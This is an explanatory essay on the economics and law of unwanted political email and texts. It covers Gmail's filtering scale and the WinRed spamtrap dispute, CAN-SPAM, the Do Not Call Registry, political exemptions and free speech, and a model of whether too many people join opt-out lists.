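Large email providers can filter more accurately because they receive more complaints. Suppose a good sender gets complaints on 0.1% of its emails and a bad one on 0.3%. A provider with 300 customers on each sender's mailing list would expect about one complaint against the bad sender and probably none against the good one, too few to tell them apart. A provider with 300,000 would expect about 900 against the bad sender and 300 against the good one. Rao and Reiley argue that such economies of scale helped concentrate email in a few companies.

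Large email providers can set rules for everyone who sends in bulk. A campaign can ignore one small provider's rules, but it can't easily give up reaching everyone with a Gmail address. A mistake by Gmail also affects all of those people at once.

Republicans have accused Google of using this power against them. In August 2025 the New York Post reported on a memo in which Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy, complained that Gmail was marking emails with links to WinRed, the party's main donation platform, as spam while letting through similar emails with links to ActBlue. Two weeks later Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned the head of Google in a letter that partisan filtering might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices.

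Spam experts told the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) that the senders' own methods were to blame. The Estonian company Koli-Lõks runs spamtraps, email addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. WinRed's emails hit these traps far more often than ActBlue's, and hits from WinRed rose nearly fourfold in the last week of July. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the blocklist SURBL, reported the same pattern and said the political content was irrelevant: "It's the mechanics, they should not end up in spamtraps."

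This explains well why a neutral filter would treat the two platforms differently, but it is weaker evidence that Gmail was neutral, because neither company can see inside Gmail's filter. The counts also aren't adjusted for how many emails each side sent. Many of Koli-Lõks's traps use old domains that someone else once owned, so some hits could come from very old lists instead of bought or scraped ones. But both kinds of list contain people who didn't ask for the email or no longer expect it.

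The letter also cited a 2022 study in which Gmail marked more Republican than Democratic email as spam. Krebs on Security calls the study debunked and says the same study found that other providers marked more Democratic email as spam. Different filters can evidently have opposite effects on the parties without anyone intending it.

Campaigns that use the same platform share its reputation, which creates a small externality. If one aggressive group gets WinRed's links onto a blocklist, a careful candidate who uses the same links may suffer too. Campaigns could provide better evidence than either side has offered, because Google shows bulk senders their own complaint rates. If Republican campaigns published low complaint rates and their emails still went to spam, Google would need to explain why.

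Republicans' earlier complaints to the courts and the Federal Election Commission failed. A federal judge dismissed the Republican National Committee's lawsuit in 2023, partly because American law protects providers that filter in good faith. The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits the government's power to tell a private company what to deliver.

### Political texts

Filtering came later to text messages than to email. Android phones had a spam folder for texts years before iPhones did, according to *The Spam Folder Is Coming for Political Texts*. In a 2025 memo, before Apple added the folder, the National Republican Senatorial Committee estimated that the change would cost it $25 million in donations and cost Republicans as a whole $500 million. The committee was trying to rally opposition to the change, so it had a reason to choose high figures.

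Phone numbers also have reputations, and the article warns that carriers may reject a campaign's texts because a scammer used the same number earlier. It advises campaigns to use clean numbers, include personal details such as the voter's polling place, and mention something urgent, such as a voting deadline. AI can follow the advice on wording for a fraction of a cent per text. If every campaign does this, personal details and urgency will no longer show that a message is worth reading, as happened with tailored job applications.

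A sender can also get around blocking by changing numbers. A Utah family sued the Republican National Committee over fundraising texts that kept coming after dozens of requests to stop. One family member reported 27 texts from 25 numbers, despite 20 stop requests, according to Krebs on Security. Blocking each number after its first text would have stopped two of the 27.

### Laws that let people refuse

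The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the main US law on unwanted email, lets companies email strangers until the recipient asks them to stop. Companies must comply with that request within ten business days, include a real postal address and avoid misleading subject lines. Gmail's own rules are stricter. Google recommends acting on unsubscribe requests within 48 hours and limits how many spam complaints a sender can receive, even for lawful email. European Union law generally requires consent before a company sends marketing email to someone who isn't already a customer.

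An opt-out under CAN-SPAM applies to one sender at a time, which means a lot of work for someone on dozens of lists, like the pollster who got texts from 40 organisations. Congress asked the FTC to consider a national do-not-email list, but in 2004 the agency advised against it because it feared spammers would ignore the list or use it to find working addresses.

A similar list for telephones did work, at least at first. The National Do Not Call Registry opened in 2003 and now holds more than 250 million numbers. In a Harris Interactive survey in early 2004, 92% of people who had joined said they were getting fewer telemarketing calls. Another early survey found that calls to people on the list fell from about 30 a month to six. Both surveys relied on people's memories and had no comparison group, but forgetfulness can't easily explain such a large drop. Anderson and de Palma also describe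 a dramatic decline in telemarketing after the list began.

The registry worked because large companies made most of the calls, and the government could find and fine them. Internet calling then made calls almost free and let callers fake their numbers, so fraudsters abroad could ignore the list. Americans made more than seven million complaints about unwanted calls in 2017. Complaints had fallen to about two million a year by 2023, but people may have stopped reporting calls. An opt-out list therefore works best against senders with a reputation and a legal address, which campaigns and charities are more likely to have than spammers.

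### Political exemptions and free speech

Political campaigns mostly don't have to obey spam and telemarketing laws. CAN-SPAM covers commercial email, and the Do Not Call Registry covers sales calls, so people on the registry can still get calls from campaigns, charities and pollsters. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 does restrict political calls and texts to mobile phones if the sender uses an autodialer without consent. But in 2021 the Supreme Court defined an autodialer as a device that generates random or sequential numbers. Campaigns usually text numbers from voter lists, so most of their systems fall outside that definition.

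The 1991 law still restricts calls that use recorded or artificial voices. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that these include AI-generated voices, so a campaign generally needs consent before using one to call someone's mobile phone. It may not need consent to have a chatbot send the same words by text.

Politicians benefit from exempting themselves, but the Constitution also makes political messages harder to restrict. In 2008 Virginia's highest court struck down a state spam law because its ban on disguising the source of bulk email also covered anonymous political and religious messages. Courts are especially strict in reviewing laws that single out political speech.

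Courts have been more willing to uphold limits on messages when the receiver makes the choice. In 1943 the Supreme Court struck down a town's ban on ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets, reasoning that householders could decide whom to turn away. In 1970 it upheld a law that let people stop a company from sending them mail they considered sexually provocative. An appeals court upheld the Do Not Call Registry in 2004, even though the registry exempts charities and campaigns. A list that let people refuse all bulk messages would therefore probably stand a better chance in court than a ban or a list for political messages alone.

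Britain shows that a democracy can require consent for political messages. Its rules on marketing email apply to parties, and in 2021 the data-protection authority fined the Conservative Party £10,000, too little to hurt a national party, over emails to 51 people who hadn't agreed to receive them.

### Do too many people opt out?

Anderson and de Palma prove that an opt-out list is better than a ban. People who stay off the list get more out of the messages than they lose in annoyance, and the senders gain too, so a ban would leave both groups worse off.

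Anderson and de Palma also find that too many people join the list, and the earlier example of free sending shows why. The receiver got a surplus of 0.05 from the messages and the senders made 0.10, not counting any annoyance. Suppose annoyance is spread evenly among people between 0 and 0.20. The three quarters of the public whose annoyance exceeds 0.05 join the list. But the messages' total benefit, including the senders' profit, is 0.15, so only the quarter whose annoyance exceeds that should join. The table shows the average total gain per person, with a second column for a public that is twice as easily annoyed.

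| Policy | Annoyance up to 0.20 | Annoyance up to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| No list | 0.050 | −0.050 |
| Opt-out list | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Only the right people opt out | 0.056 | 0.028 |

The list does better than the ban in both columns, but it does better than having no list only when people are more easily annoyed. The number of people who join is a poor measure of how annoyed they are. Anderson and de Palma cite evidence that most people wouldn't pay even a small fee to join the earlier state lists, yet millions joined the national list, which was free.

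People who join an opt-out list might also be the least likely to buy. If so, senders lose less than the example assumes, and each remaining person becomes more valuable to them. Anderson and de Palma point out that people who stay off the list could then receive more messages than before.

The argument that too many people opt out counts the senders' profit as a gain to society. As with attention bonds, this makes little sense for rival campaigns. If the senders' gains cancel out completely, the people who join the list are exactly the ones who should. In that case, with annoyance up to 0.20, having no list produces an average loss of 0.05 per person, while the opt-out list produces a small gain. The economic case for an opt-out list is therefore strongest for the political messages that American law exempts. In Murmuration's survey, 71% of people said they would join one.
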